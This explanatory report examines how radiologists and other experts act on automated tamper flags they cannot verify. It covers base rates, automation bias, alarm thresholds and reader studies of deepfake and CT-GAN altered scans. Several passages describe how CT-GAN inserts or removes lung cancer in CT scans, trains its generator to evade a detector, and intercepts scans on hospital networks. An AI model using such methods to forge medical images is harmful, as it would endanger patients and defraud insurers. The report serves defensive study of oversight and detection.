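# How experts act on automated tamper flags they cannot check, and how oversight fails as a result

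## What a tamper flag is and what the expert can check

A tamper flag is a verdict by a program, called a detector, that someone has faked or altered an item, such as an image, a file or a log. Doctors, security analysts, editors and examiners may receive such flags. A good forgery can look exactly like the real thing, so these experts may have to act on a flag they cannot confirm.

Suppose a radiologist opens a CT scan of a patient's chest, a three-dimensional image built from X-ray slices. It shows a nodule, a small lump that may be cancer, and nothing in the image looks out of place. The viewing software displays the words "possibly altered" in the corner of the screen.

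The case is invented, but software for altering medical scans and software for detecting the alterations both exist. In *CT-GAN*, Mirsky, Mahler and colleagues (2019) describe software that adds lung cancer to a CT scan or removes it. They also intercepted scans on a working hospital's network to show that an attacker could reach them on their way from the scanner to the doctor. *Machine Learning based Medical Image Deepfake Detection* (2021) compares programs meant to detect such edits.

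The radiologist can follow the flag and leave the nodule out of the diagnosis. They can dismiss the flag and report the nodule as usual. Or they can delay the report and look for other evidence by checking an earlier scan, calling the scanner room, or ordering a repeat scan.

If the nodule is fake and the radiologist dismisses the flag, a healthy patient faces a biopsy, surgery, or at least follow-up scans. Mirsky and colleagues point out that this lesser harm may be all the attacker wants, for instance if the patient is a political candidate whom a cancer scare would drive out of a race. If the nodule is real and the radiologist follows a mistaken flag, a patient with cancer is sent home. Doctors often treat on the strength of a scan alone, so a later test may not catch either mistake. Looking for more evidence is safer, but it takes time, and a repeat CT scan gives the patient another dose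 of X-rays.

Insurers, claimants and hospitals are at risk as well as patients. Someone can defraud an insurer by adding a spinal fracture to their own scan, and a false flag on a genuine fracture can make an honest claimant look like a fraud. An attacker might also alter a few scans in a hospital's archive and demand money to reveal which ones. Most of the harm would come from doubt about the unaltered scans.

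Following a bare flag is also not straightforward, because the flag does not show what the original scan looked like. The attacker may have added the visible nodule, removed a different one, or changed something irrelevant. A radiologist who fully believes the flag knows that the scan is unreliable but still does not know whether the patient has cancer.

Flags also differ in the methods that produce them. A scanner can attach a digital signature to each scan, which is a code computed from the file's contents, and a later mismatch shows that the file has changed. A watermark is a hidden signal in the image that tampering disturbs. A machine-learning detector looks for statistical traces, such as a patch of noise that does not match its surroundings, and returns an estimate. The radiologist needs to know which of these methods produced a "possibly altered" flag, because any of them could have.

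### Three kinds of tampering

An expert's chance of noticing tampering depends on what the attacker changed. *A machine and human reader study on AI diagnosis model safety* (Zhou, Zuley and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes several attacks on medical images, three of which matter well beyond medicine.

One kind of forgery is wholly synthetic and has no original. *Deepfake X-Rays Fool Radiologists and AI* (2026), a press release from the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA), describes X-ray images that researchers made with ChatGPT and with RoentGen, a program built to generate chest X-rays. The lead researcher worries that a fabricated fracture could support a fraudulent claim in court. An invented log from a server that never ran would be the same kind of forgery.

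Zhou and colleagues argue that radiologists can catch wholly synthetic images in practice because they also have the patient's history, earlier scans and clinical notes, and the anatomy in a synthetic image will not match these records. This is plausible when the hospital already has the patient's records, but it does not help with a first visit or a single image in a lawyer's file.

A local edit leaves most of the item authentic and changes only the part that matters. CT-GAN edits lung scans this way. The software picks a spot in the lung, cuts out a small block of the scan, blanks the middle of the block and uses a neural network to fill the gap to match the surrounding tissue. The network fills the gap with cancer if it was trained on cancerous samples, and with healthy tissue if it was trained on healthy ones. The software then adds noise to hide the smoothing and pastes the block back.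 The network was trained to evade detection by a second network, which was trained to distinguish its output from real images.

Earlier scans are less useful for detecting an edited scan than a wholly fabricated one, because everything outside the edited block is the patient's own body and will match the record. The only discrepancy is a nodule that was not there last year, and the scan was taken to look for new nodules.

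The remaining kind of change misleads a program but is too small for a person to see. For example, an attacker adds faint noise to an image, and a diagnostic AI returns the wrong answer. Zhou and colleagues think an expert may catch this easily, because the AI's output will contradict what the image plainly shows. That is true for a radiologist who reads the image independently, but not for people who use a program because they cannot get the answer from the image themselves.

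Invisible noise also undermines a natural way of testing a flag, which is to look closely at the image. A radiologist who finds nothing wrong has some evidence against a clumsy local edit but none against invisible noise, so the flag may still be correct.

### What the expert is in a position to check

An expert who receives an automated verdict can be in one of three positions, and the same behaviour can be sensible in one and careless in another.

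Sometimes a person can check whether an automated alert is right. In *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues, 2017), medical students prescribed drugs in a simulated hospital system that raised alerts about dangerous prescriptions. Some of the alerts were wrong, but students could check any of them by opening a standard drug reference from the alert itself. The instructions told them to trust the reference wherever the two disagreed.

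Sometimes the expert cannot tell by looking whether an item was tampered with, but can get independent signals, meaning evidence about the item that does not come from the detector. The radiologist with the flagged chest scan is usually in this position. Examining the nodule may not settle the question, but a repeat scan could help, as could a provenance record, which is a signed or logged history that shows where a file came from and whether it has changed.

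Sometimes the expert cannot check a flag at all. An expert witness may receive one image file with no patient to rescan and no record of where the file has been. A security analyst may have a log whose only copy was on the machine the intruder controlled.

*Effect of AI Performance, Perceived Risk, and Trust on Human Dependence* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2024) starts from the premise that people cannot reliably spot deepfakes (convincing synthetic or altered media) and cannot tell how well they are doing. The premise concerns ordinary users and photographs of faces, so the first part may not hold for specialists. The second part is more likely to, because outside a laboratory nobody tells them the true answer afterwards, and they can act on flags for years without learning which were right.

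The same person can move between these positions in a day. Hondrich and Ruschemeier (2023), in *Bias through Verifiability*, argue that a human role in an automated decision is meaningful only if the human can verify the output. They say this ability depends on the system, the user and the circumstances, and that the weakest of the three limits it. The paper is short and conceptual, and the weakest-link claim is a proposal, but it fits the chest scan well. A radiologist who could order a repeat scan on a quiet afternoon may be unable to do so at night with the patient already on the way to surgery.

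Most research on how people use automation concerns people who can see the answer for themselves. Lyell and colleagues note that most work on over-trust in automation comes from aviation and process control, where operators often have other readings to consult. In one such experiment, *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display* (Wickens and Colcombe, 2007), student pilots received a collision alert together with a traffic display that showed the aircraft, so a pilot who doubted the alert could check it there. The subject here is the other two positions, in which looking does not settle the question, so lessons from pilots and prescribers should be applied to them with care.

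### Acting on a flag, and acting on silence

The absence of a flag can also influence an expert. If the software had shown nothing beside the chest scan, the radiologist might have taken that as a sign that the scan was authentic. Joachim Meyer, an engineer who studies warning systems, distinguishes responses to a warning from responses to its absence in *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings* (2004). Compliance is acting as the warning directs when it appears, and reliance is taking no precautions when no warning appears. Many authors use "reliance" for any dependence on a machine, but the narrow sense is more useful for tamper flags because the two responses can go wrong separately.

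Compliance and reliance should also rest on different facts. According to Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler in *On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance* (2012), compliance should depend on how many flagged items have been tampered with, and reliance on how many unflagged items are authentic. A detector can deserve one without the other. For example, if a program flags a file only when its digital signature fails to match, a flag is strong evidence that the file has changed, but the lack of a flag is no evidence that a file that never had a signature is authentic.

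To measure either response, a researcher needs to know what the person would have done with no detector. Wiczorek and colleagues use a quantity from signal detection theory, the mathematics of telling signals from noise. Put in terms of tampering, let H be the share of tampered items that the person calls tampered, and F the share of authentic items that the person calls tampered. The person's threshold is then

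c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

where z converts a share into a position on the normal curve. A low c means that the person is quick to call things tampered. Compliance is c with no detector minus c when a flag appears, and reliance is c when the detector indicates "no threat" minus c with no detector. Zero means that the detector's message changed nothing. The measure suits tamper flags because it does not require any skill at spotting fakes. Someone who guesses blindly still has a threshold, and a flag can still move it.

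The two responses can lead to two kinds of error. A commission error is following a wrong flag, as when the radiologist discards a real nodule. An omission error is missing something because no flag appeared, as when the radiologist accepts an altered scan that was not flagged. Some definitions of commission error imply blame. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* (2026) reserves the term for clinicians who follow wrong advice while holding information that contradicts it. For tamper flags, it is better to use the term to describe only what happened, because an expert without contrary information can also follow a wrong flag, and the patient is no better off.

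A flag can also fail because of alert fatigue. In *Alert Fatigue*, the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality uses the term for busy workers who become desensitised to warnings and so ignore them or respond badly. *Alarm fatigue in healthcare*, a 2025 review, tried to produce a single definition but found the published descriptions too loose and varied. In *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) distinguish two mechanisms that the term conflates: overload, when there is too much to process, and desensitisation, when the same alert keeps coming back.

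In this report, alert fatigue means that people pay less attention to alarms, and respond to them less, after many have been false or unimportant. It is easy to confuse with sound judgement. An analyst who gives a detector's flags little weight after seeing hundreds of false alarms may have learned how unreliable they are. Fatigue is the better word when the analyst no longer reads the flags.

### Why deference can be reasonable

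Deference means adopting a verdict because of its source, which is not in itself a fault. Doctors routinely defer to laboratory results without repeating the chemistry, and the radiologist already defers to the scanner. If a detector can tell altered scans from authentic ones and the radiologist cannot, the radiologist will be wrong more often by overruling it on a hunch.

Whether an expert is justified in deferring to a flag depends on how often such flags are right and on what the expert plans to do. How often they are right depends on how rare tampering is and how good the detector is. The same flag may be strong enough to justify a repeat scan but far too weak to justify ignoring a nodule.

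A detector's past accuracy may also not carry over to the item being checked. Mirsky and colleagues warn that many forgery detectors were developed for flat photographs from ordinary cameras, while a CT scan is three-dimensional and has a very different noise pattern. Good results on photographs would be a poor reason to defer to such a detector on a chest CT.

Automation bias, by contrast, is a fault by definition. Lyell and colleagues use an established wording in which automated cues become a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". Romeo and Conti (2025), in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, describe people who favour a machine's recommendation over their own judgement even when contrary and more accurate information is available. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, describe over-reliance that can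 persist despite contradictory information. In each account, the person neglects either a source they should have consulted or evidence they already had.

Automation bias depends on whether the expert neglected available checks, not on whether the flag was correct. A radiologist might compare earlier scans, order a repeat, find both inconclusive and then follow a flag that turns out to be false. That is a commission error but not automation bias. Following a flag without opening the earlier scans is automation bias even if the flag is correct.

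The definitions don't fit well when the expert cannot check the item, because there is then no other evidence about it to neglect. Breakthrough Journal's *When the Machine Is Usually Right*, an essay about everyday users of AI, suggests that automation bias "changes form" at this point, and that people start to leave all the thinking to the AI. An expert can still make mistakes here, by failing to ask how reliable the detector is on similar items or by presenting its verdict as their own finding. A report that reads "alteration confirmed by radiologist" records two judgements when there was only one. "The software flagged this scan and I can see nothing wrong with it" would be accurate, and the next doctor would know from it that nobody has yet checked the flag.

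## Theory: what a flag is worth to someone who cannot check it

A flag's worth depends on how good the detector is and how common tampering is. The frequency of tampering is easy to overlook, but it can matter more than the quality of the detector.

### How many flags are right

Suppose a detector screens 100,000 medical images and attackers have altered 100 of them, so the base rate of tampering is 1 in 1,000. The detector's sensitivity is 90%, so it flags 90 of the altered images and misses 10. Its false alarm rate is 5%, so it also flags 4,995 of the 99,900 authentic images. It raises 5,085 flags in total, and 90 of them are right, which gives a predictive value (the share of flags that are right) of 1.8%.

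The general formula comes from Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability in light of new evidence:

P(tampered | flag) = P(flag | tampered) × P(tampered) / P(flag)

Some flags fall on tampered images and the rest on authentic ones, so P(flag) is the sum of the two. With s for sensitivity, f for the false alarm rate and b for the base rate, this gives

predictive value = s·b / [s·b + f·(1 − b)]

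In the example, the probability of tampering given a flag is 0.0009 / (0.0009 + 0.04995), or about 0.018. The calculation is easier to do mentally with odds. A flag multiplies the odds of tampering by s/f, here 18, so odds of 1 to 999 become 18 to 999, or about 1 to 55.

Now suppose that half of the 100,000 images are fake. The same detector raises 45,000 true flags and 2,500 false ones, so 95% of its flags are right. Many experiments use about this mix, since a session with one fake per thousand images would be very long. Participants in such an experiment do well to follow every flag, but a radiologist who did so in the first example would be wrong about 98 of every 100 flagged images.

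Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014), in *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, used this effect to vary how often a simulated alarm was right. They fixed its sensitivity at 80% and its false alarm rate at 40%, and by changing only how often faults occurred, they moved the share of correct alarms from 10% to 90%. Improving the detector helps less than one might hope. Getty, Swets and colleagues (1995), in *System Operator Response to Warnings of Danger*, note that predictive value is often low even for very sensitive detectors with very strict thresholds. For half of the flags in the example to be right, the false alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to 0.09%.

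The base rate of 1 in 1,000 is only an illustration. If attackers alter 1 scan in 100,000, about 1 in 5,500 of the detector's flags is correct.

The detector leaves the other 94,915 images unflagged, and 10 of those are altered, about 1 in 9,500. The rate is this low mainly because tampering was rare to begin with. If half the images were altered, nearly 10% of the unflagged ones would be too.

### What a human reviewer adds

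One way to reduce false flags is to have a person review each flagged image. Suppose this reviewer is right 75% of the time, on real and altered images alike, and that their mistakes are independent of the detector's. They confirm about 67 of the 90 true flags and 1,249 of the 4,995 false ones, which raises the predictive value to about 5%. The review removes three quarters of the false flags, but also a quarter of the true ones. About a third of the altered images now get through, including the 10 that the detector missed.

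A reader at chance is right half the time on both altered and unaltered images. Such a reader in effect discards half the flags at random, leaving 45 true flags and about 2,500 false ones. The predictive value is still 1.8%, but more than half of the altered images now get through, compared with 10% under the detector alone.

The same holds for any reader who confirms true and false flags at the same rate. A reader who confirms 90% of both discards a tenth of the true flags without making the remaining flags more reliable. Confirming every flag avoids that loss but doesn't improve reliability either.

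A reader's check also adds less when the reader and the detector make the same mistakes. Suppose authentic images with an odd patch of noise tend to set off the detector, and the reader also takes odd patches for signs of tampering. The reader will then confirm most of the false flags, and the predictive value will barely change. AI checkers that share errors have the same problem. A reader's accuracy on ordinary images is therefore a poor guide to how much they add on flagged ones, which were selected for the features that set off the detector.

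### When to act on a flag

A low predictive value does not settle what to do. People buckle seat belts against much smaller risks. The decision depends on the costs of the two possible mistakes. Let C_false be the cost of acting on an authentic item, and C_miss the cost of failing to act on a tampered one, each measured against the right decision for that item. If p is the probability of tampering, acting costs (1 − p) × C_false on average, and not acting costs p × C_miss. Acting is cheaper when

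p × C_miss > (1 − p) × C_false

which rearranges to

p > C_false / (C_false + C_miss)

With p at 1.8%, a miss must cost about 55 times as much as a false alarm before it makes sense to act.

Whether it does depends on what "act" means. If the radiologist orders a repeat scan, a false alarm does little harm compared with needless surgery, and a ratio above 55 is quite possible. If the radiologist leaves the nodule out of the report, a false alarm is the worse mistake, because it sends a cancer patient home. The threshold is then above 50%, and a flag that is right 1.8% of the time is far below it.

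To an expert with no independent signal, each of the 5,085 flagged images has the same 1.8% chance of being altered. If the stakes are also the same for every image, whatever justifies acting on one flag justifies acting on all of them, so the expert can choose a general policy but has no basis for deciding case by case.

Over the 100,000 images there are three policies worth considering:

| Policy | False alarms | Misses | Cheapest when a miss costs |
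|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore every flag | 0 | 100 | less than about 55 false alarms |
| Act on flagged images only | 4,995 | 10 | between about 55 and 9,500 false alarms |
| Act on every image | 99,900 | 0 | more than about 9,500 false alarms |

The detector helps this expert only in the middle row, because in the other two they would do the same without it. If the two mistakes are equally bad, the expert should ignore every flag, which leads to 100 mistakes instead of 5,005. Manzey and colleagues make the same point about alarms in general. People who cannot cross-check an alarm are right most often if they respond to every alarm when most are true and to none when most are false.

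Even weak evidence changes this. For the reader who is right 75% of the time, the odds against tampering fall from about 55:1 to about 18:1 if a flagged image also looks altered, and rise to about 166:1 if it looks fine. So if a miss is between 18 and 166 times as bad as a false alarm, this reader should act on a flag when the image looks altered to them and dismiss it when the image looks fine.

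Evidence about whether a scan was tampered with can come from outside the image. A political candidate's scan is more likely than most to be targeted during a campaign, so a radiologist who knows whose scan it is can start from a higher base rate. The stakes also differ between patients. An expert who sees nothing unusual in any image can therefore have good grounds for treating two flags differently, as long as those grounds are differences like these and not a hunch about the pixels.

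### Responding to some of the alarms

People who cannot check alarms often respond to some and ignore others. In probability matching, they respond to alarms about as often as the alarms are true. Ellerby and Tunney, in *Probability Matching on a Simple Simulated Foraging Task*, describe probability matching as the extreme case of a wider tendency to spread choices across options even when this lowers the total reward.

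If 70% of alarms are true, someone who responds to all of them is right 70% of the time, while someone who responds to a random 70% is right 58% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). In the tampering example, a matcher would act on about 90 of the 5,085 flags, and fewer than two of those would be on altered images.

In *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995) tested 138 undergraduates who had to respond to alarms while busy with a demanding task. Depending on the condition, 25%, 50% or 75% of the alarms were true. About 90% of the students matched their response rate to the share of alarms that were true, and about 10% responded to all alarms or to none.

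Manzey and colleagues found more mixed results. In their first experiment, 56 students worked in a simulated chemical plant, where an alarm went off when a container seemed to hold a faulty product. The students could send the container back or let it pass, but could not test it. They gained points for right decisions and lost as many for wrong ones, so ignoring the alarms was the better policy whenever fewer than half were true. When 70% or 90% were true, 16 of 21 students responded to nearly every alarm, which was the better policy at those rates. When half or fewer were true, 16 of 35 ignored nearly all of them, another 16 responded to some, and 3 responded to every one. Most of those who responded to some did so more often than matching would predict.

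That experiment comes close to the theoretical case, because the students could not check anything and knew how good the alarm was. They had practised on 100 containers with feedback and then seen a table of the alarm's true performance. But nearly half of those with unreliable alarms responded in a way that no weighting of misses against false alarms could justify. Manzey and colleagues suspect that these students compromised because they were reluctant to simply ignore an alarm. The students were looking after imaginary chemicals, so we don't know how often radiologists or security analysts would do the same. Those professionals may be even more reluctant to ignore a flag, since someone may later ask why they did.

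Matching is hard to spot from outside. An expert who acts on a third of their flags and dismisses the rest appears to be exercising judgement, and may sincerely believe they are. To find out, someone would have to check whether the flags the expert followed were right more often than the ones they dismissed.

### What false alarms and misses do to trust

A rule for responding to flags does not cover what to do when no flag appears. On Meyer's account, false alarms make flags less believable, which should reduce compliance, the tendency to act on a flag. Misses should reduce reliance, the tendency to assume nothing is wrong when there is no flag, because they make that assumption less believable.

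The arithmetic mostly supports this for false alarms. If the detector's false alarm rate doubles to 10%, its predictive value halves to 0.9%, while the chance that an unflagged image is altered hardly changes. More misses, however, change both figures substantially. If sensitivity falls from 90% to 50%, unflagged images are about five times as likely to be altered, and the detector's predictive value drops from 1.8% to 1% because it raises fewer true flags. A perfectly rational user would then become warier of both a flag and the absence of one.

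Real users show a different asymmetry. Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2007) compared a perfect automated aid with one prone to false alarms and one prone to misses. False alarms reduced both compliance and reliance, whereas misses reduced only reliance. Each faulty aid had one message that was right 56% of the time and another that was always right. Real detectors are seldom perfect in either message, so the difference between the messages may have been unusually easy to notice. Rice (2009) had people search aerial photographs for weapons and found that false alarms mainly reduced compliance and misses mainly reduced reliance, but each also somewhat reduced the other response.

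So compliance and reliance are distinct enough to need measuring separately, but a detector that raises many false alarms may also lose people's trust when it is silent. One proposed explanation is that people notice false alarms more than misses, because a false alarm interrupts them and then turns out to be nothing.

This explanation probably doesn't apply to tamper flags. If nobody can check the flags, nobody learns when the detector has raised a false alarm or missed a forgery, so neither error can reduce trust through experience. People can only go by what they have heard about the detector, which is why Zhou and colleagues could vary a supposed deepfake detector's false alarm rate by telling participants different numbers.

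People may also be unable to ignore a warning they know is worthless. *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings* reports an experiment in which students looked for a visual signal with the help of a warning indicator. The students partly adjusted to how valid the warnings were, but they kept responding to invalid ones until the end. Invalid warnings were hardest to ignore when the display merged them with the information the students were judging. A "possibly altered" label printed on the scan itself would merge the two in this way.

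### A person behind an alarm

So far we have treated the detector's threshold, the amount of suspicion needed to raise a flag, as fixed. Sorkin and Woods (1985) showed in *Systems with Human Monitors* that the usual way of setting it is wrong when a person decides how to respond to the alarm.

Sorkin and Woods model the alarm and the person as two noisy channels. The alarm takes a reading from the system it monitors and goes off if the reading passes a threshold. The person, once alerted, looks at the data, gets their own noisy reading, and confirms or rejects the alarm. The two readings are partly correlated because both come from the same events. Designers usually pick the threshold that gives the alarm alone the best balance of detections and false alarms. Sorkin and Woods found that a different threshold gives the best performance for the alarm and the person together, and that it depends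 on how the person monitors and how much other work they have.

Invented figures show how this can happen. In the earlier example, the reader who was right 75% of the time reviewed 5,085 flags and confirmed about 1,300, of which 67 were true. Suppose a stricter threshold lowers the detector's sensitivity to 70% and its false alarm rate to 0.5%. The reader now gets 70 true flags and 500 false ones. If the lighter load lets them study each image properly and be right 90% of the time, they confirm 63 true flags and 50 false ones. Although the detector catches far fewer fakes than before, the detector and reader together catch nearly as many, and more than half of the confirmed flags are right.

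None of this helps someone with no independent signal. However long they spend on an image, their own reading carries no information about tampering, so they can only pass the detector's flags on or discard some at random. The best they can do is act on every flag or on none. The cost rule then has to be applied when the threshold is set, so whoever sets it makes the real decision, perhaps years earlier and in another company. If that person assumed that a radiologist would weed out the false flags, they will have set the threshold too low.

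People who have some evidence of their own tend to use the flag too little. The best strategy is to demand less evidence of tampering than usual when there is a flag, and more when there is none. According to *Identifying Inefficient Strategies in Automation-Aided Signal Detection* (2022), earlier research suggests that people shift in the right direction but not far enough. *Benchmarking Automation-Aided Signal Detection* likewise starts from the finding that people tend to disregard imperfect aids even when the advice could help. This underuse is a different failing from automation bias, and advice such as "trust your own eyes" needs care because it would make the underuse worse.

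### When to adopt another's judgement

Philosophers have asked when a person should simply adopt someone else's opinion. Elga (2007), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, begins with a weather forecaster. If she puts the chance of rain at 60%, so does Elga. He defers both to her information, because she has all his weather data and more, and to her judgement, meaning the way she forms opinions from that data.

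A drunk forecaster may have excellent data and draw the wrong conclusions from it, while a sober one may reason perfectly but not know that Elga has been secretly seeding the clouds. *Two mistakes about credence and chance* (Hall 2004) draws the same distinction between having information and reasoning well from it, while discussing how confidence should follow objective chance.

Elga calls an adviser an "expert" if one should defer to her in both ways, and a "guru" if one should defer to her judgement but has information that she lacks. With an expert, one's probability for a claim H should simply equal hers. With a guru it should be

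P(H | adviser has P′) = P′(H | X)

where P′ stands for the adviser's probabilities and X is one's extra information. In words, one should believe what the adviser would believe if she knew X as well.

A tamper detector has information that the radiologist lacks, such as statistical traces in the noise that no eye can see. But the radiologist may know how rare tampering is in their hospital, which the detector does not take into account. Suppose the detector learned from a collection in which half the images were fake, and it displays "95% likely altered" for a scan. A radiologist who treats it as an expert will be 95% confident that the scan is altered. One who treats it as a guru will also accept everything the detector found in the image, but will combine it with the hospital's rate of tampering. If 1 scan in 1,000 is altered there, this radiologist will be about 2% confident.

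Treating the detector as a guru still means trusting its judgement completely, and Elga thinks that the adviser and the circumstances rarely justify this. For example, if the forecaster announced that it would rain eggplants, he would conclude that she had gone crazy. Even a perfect adviser does not deserve absolute trust, because people can be wrong about which advisers are good. Elga leaves open how far to trust a particular adviser, which he calls a huge question and specific to each field, but this is the question that matters for tamper flags.

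An adviser is calibrated if their stated probabilities match how often things happen, so that what they call 30% likely happens 30% of the time. In *Expert deference as a belief revision schema*, Roussos (2020) argues that deferring to an adviser who may not be calibrated amounts to treating them as if they were. This can be reasonable when one does not know in which direction the adviser errs, since their figure is still likely to be better than an uninformed guess. His main example is a person in London whose weather app shows a 30% chance of a hurricane. Because this person has never thought about London hurricanes and has no sensible starting estimate to combine with the app's figure, Roussos proposes that they adopt the figure directly.

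Many radiologists may be in a similar position because they have never considered how often scans are altered. But the detector that displays 95% is known to overstate the chance of tampering, because its figure assumes that half of all scans are fake. Even a poor guess at the base rate gives a better figure. A radiologist who guesses 1 in 100, ten times too high, gets 15%, which is much closer to 1.8% than 95% is. Roussos also says explicitly that he means advisers who deserve deference, and a detector has not yet been shown to deserve it.

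People usually come to trust a tool through its track record. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) gives the example of a washing machine that predicts how long a cycle will take. Its owner can compare the predictions with the actual times and learn how far to trust them. An expert who never finds out which flags were right cannot learn this way, no matter how much experience they have.

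Experience alone does little to help an expert tell a good detector from a worthless one. Over 100,000 images, the detector in the example raises about 5,085 flags, while a worthless one that flags 5% of images at random raises about 5,000, a difference that chance could easily produce. An expert who never learns which images were altered could use either detector for a whole career and be unable to say which one they had. If they think each equally likely, the chance that a flagged image is altered is about 0.9%, half of what it would be if they knew the detector was good.

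Experts who cannot check a flag can still rely on a track record gathered by others. In *the emergent basis of expert trust*, simulated agents learn whom to trust by giving more weight to peers who have done well, and they learn faster when they share reputations. A hospital could similarly have someone test the detector on scans from its own machines, some deliberately altered so that the right answers are known. The test would measure the detector's sensitivity and false alarm rate, but only for the kinds of forgery it included, and it would not show how common real tampering is.

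*Epistemic Deference to AI* (2025) argues that an AI's output is one reason to weigh alongside others and does not replace human judgement. An expert who cannot check the image has few other reasons, but they include the base rate of tampering and the consequences of a wrong decision. These considerations can lead the radiologist to order a repeat scan while correctly believing that the flag is probably wrong.

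## Reader studies: how often experts see tampering unaided

Inspecting a flagged item helps experts only if they can tell tampered items from authentic ones better than chance. Reader studies test this by showing specialists a mix of real and fake images and counting the correct answers. The evidence comes from medical images, so it is a poor guide to what a security analyst can see in a log.

### Before anyone mentions fakes

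The study behind the RSNA press release appeared in the journal *Radiology* in March 2026. Mickael Tordjman of Mount Sinai in New York and his colleagues recruited 17 radiologists from 12 centres in six countries, some still in training and others with up to 40 years of experience. The researchers first showed the radiologists 154 X-rays of chests, spines and limbs without revealing the purpose of the study. Half were authentic, and ChatGPT, running GPT-4o, had generated the other half. The radiologists rated each image's quality and gave a diagnosis, and the researchers asked whether they had noticed anything unusual.

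Seven of the 17 radiologists (41%) said that some of the images were AI-generated. The abstract in Neuroscience News' *AI-Generated Medical Images Deceive Even Top Radiologists* gives the 41% as a share of radiologists, but other accounts misreport it. *The Other Side of the Stethoscope*, a journal article on deepfakes for clinicians, gives it as the share of fake images that the radiologists caught. JUCM's *Deepfake X-Rays Could Be Hard To Spot*, a news item in an urgent-care journal, gives it as the share of radiologists who thought the fakes had poor technical quality.

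Read correctly, the result gives no detection rate per image, because a radiologist who doubted one X-ray counts the same as one who spotted all 77 fakes. It does mean that ten radiologists worked through a set in which half the images were fake and did not mention fakes even when asked about oddities. Many of them had no reason to think of fakes. According to *AI-generated X-rays stump radiologists* (Blum, 2026), 76% of the participants did not know that tools like ChatGPT could make realistic X-rays.

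The radiologists also diagnosed real and fake X-rays equally well, with about 92% accuracy on both, according to JUCM. A doctor therefore cannot expect to notice a fake because it is hard to interpret.

Local edits were harder still to notice in the CT-GAN experiment of 2019. Mirsky and colleagues asked three radiologists, with two, five and seven years of experience, to diagnose 80 complete CT scans of the lungs. The software had added cancer to 30 healthy scans and removed every nodule from 30 scans of cancer patients, and the other 20 were authentic. The radiologists knew nothing about this. Their combined results can be counted by scan or by nodule:

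| | By scan | By nodule |
|---|---|---|
| Added cancer, read as real | 89 of 90 (99%) | 98 of 102 (96%) |
| Removed cancer, read as healthy | 81 of 90 (90%) | 174 of 183 (95%) |

These totals are sums of the three readers' results. Mirsky and colleagues report higher averages for removal than the count by scan, 94% in one place and 95.8% in another. One radiologist noticed some noise at the site of one removal, but none reported anything else abnormal.

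On the authentic scans, the same radiologists found cancer in 29 of 30 readings where it was present and never reported it where it was absent. Their results on scans with cancer removed are not a sign of carelessness, because a good removal leaves nothing to find, so "healthy" correctly describes what the scan shows.

### After a warning

Tordjman and colleagues next told the radiologists that some of the X-rays were fake and had them sort the images into real and AI-generated. Their average accuracy was 75%, compared with 50% for guessing, and individual scores ranged from 58% to 92%. On another 110 chest X-rays, half of them made with RoentGen, the average was 70%. Blum reports that the radiologists were about as confident in their answers on fake images as on real ones.

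The cues radiologists used to spot fakes were matters of degree. Hall (2026), in *Can Radiologists Identify Fake Radiographs Created with AI?*, lists the most common as overly smooth bones, uniform grain and slightly unnatural soft tissue. Some real patients also have smooth bones, and makers of image generators can remove such traces in the next version.

A larger study found similar accuracy. Robert Cronshaw and Michelle Williams of the University of Edinburgh asked 182 radiologists to judge 30 images, 20 of them fake. AuntMinnie's *Radiologists can identify three out of four AI-generated images* reports that they recognised 75% of the fakes and 83% of the real images. They did better on X-rays (91%) and ultrasound (88%) than on MRI (77%) and CT (70%), though each of these figures is based on only a few images. Only 24% of the radiologists recognised the most convincing fake, a CT scan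 of a head.

Experts do much worse with newer image generators. In *Detectability and healthcare implications of generative AI–synthesized chest radiographs* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), four radiologists judged 1,600 chest X-rays that showed one of four conditions, such as pneumonia or a collapsed lung. They knew to look for AI-generated images but not that 80% of the set was fake. They caught 45% of the fakes and mistook 7.6% of the authentic X-rays for fakes. In all, they called about 38% of the images fake, less than half the true share.

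Wang and colleagues generated half of their fakes from a written description alone. For the other half, they also gave the generator a real patient's normal X-ray, and it added the disease. The radiologists caught 56% of the fakes made from text alone but only 34% of those made from a real X-ray. The second method is close to a local edit because the result keeps much of the real patient's anatomy and texture. It is also the obvious method for fraud, since anyone with a normal X-ray of their own can make it show disease.

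We can put these rates into the odds calculation for the detector in the theory section, whose flags left odds of about 1 to 55 that an image was altered. Suppose a radiologist who does as well as Wang and colleagues' readers did on the harder fakes inspects a flagged image. If it looks fake to them, the odds rise to about 1 to 12. If it looks fine, they fall only to about 1 to 78, which takes the probability of tampering from 1.8% to 1.3%. So a radiologist who finds nothing wrong with a flagged image has learned very little about whether the flag is right. (This assumes that the radiologist's mistakes are independent of the detector's, and the rates come from only four readers.)

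A warning did not help much against CT-GAN either. Mirsky and colleagues told their three radiologists about the attack and gave them 20 more scans, half of them altered. The radiologists still misdiagnosed 60% of the scans with added cancer and 87% of those with removed cancer, which appear to be 9 and 13 of 15 readings. Elsewhere the paper gives 70% and 90%, which would be the averages if a cancer-screening program were counted as a fourth reader that failed every time.

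The results for individual sites are worse. The radiologists correctly identified 2 of 30 places where the software had removed a nodule, and they wrongly suspected a removal at 5 of 23 unaltered places. The numbers are small, but in these results a radiologist's suspicion of a removal was not evidence that one had occurred.

Cruder forgeries can be easier to spot. When Mirsky and colleagues pasted ready-made nodules into ten scans, one of the same radiologists caught all ten, but also called three of ten authentic scans fake. An expert who has caught only clumsy fakes may therefore overestimate their ability to spot tampering.

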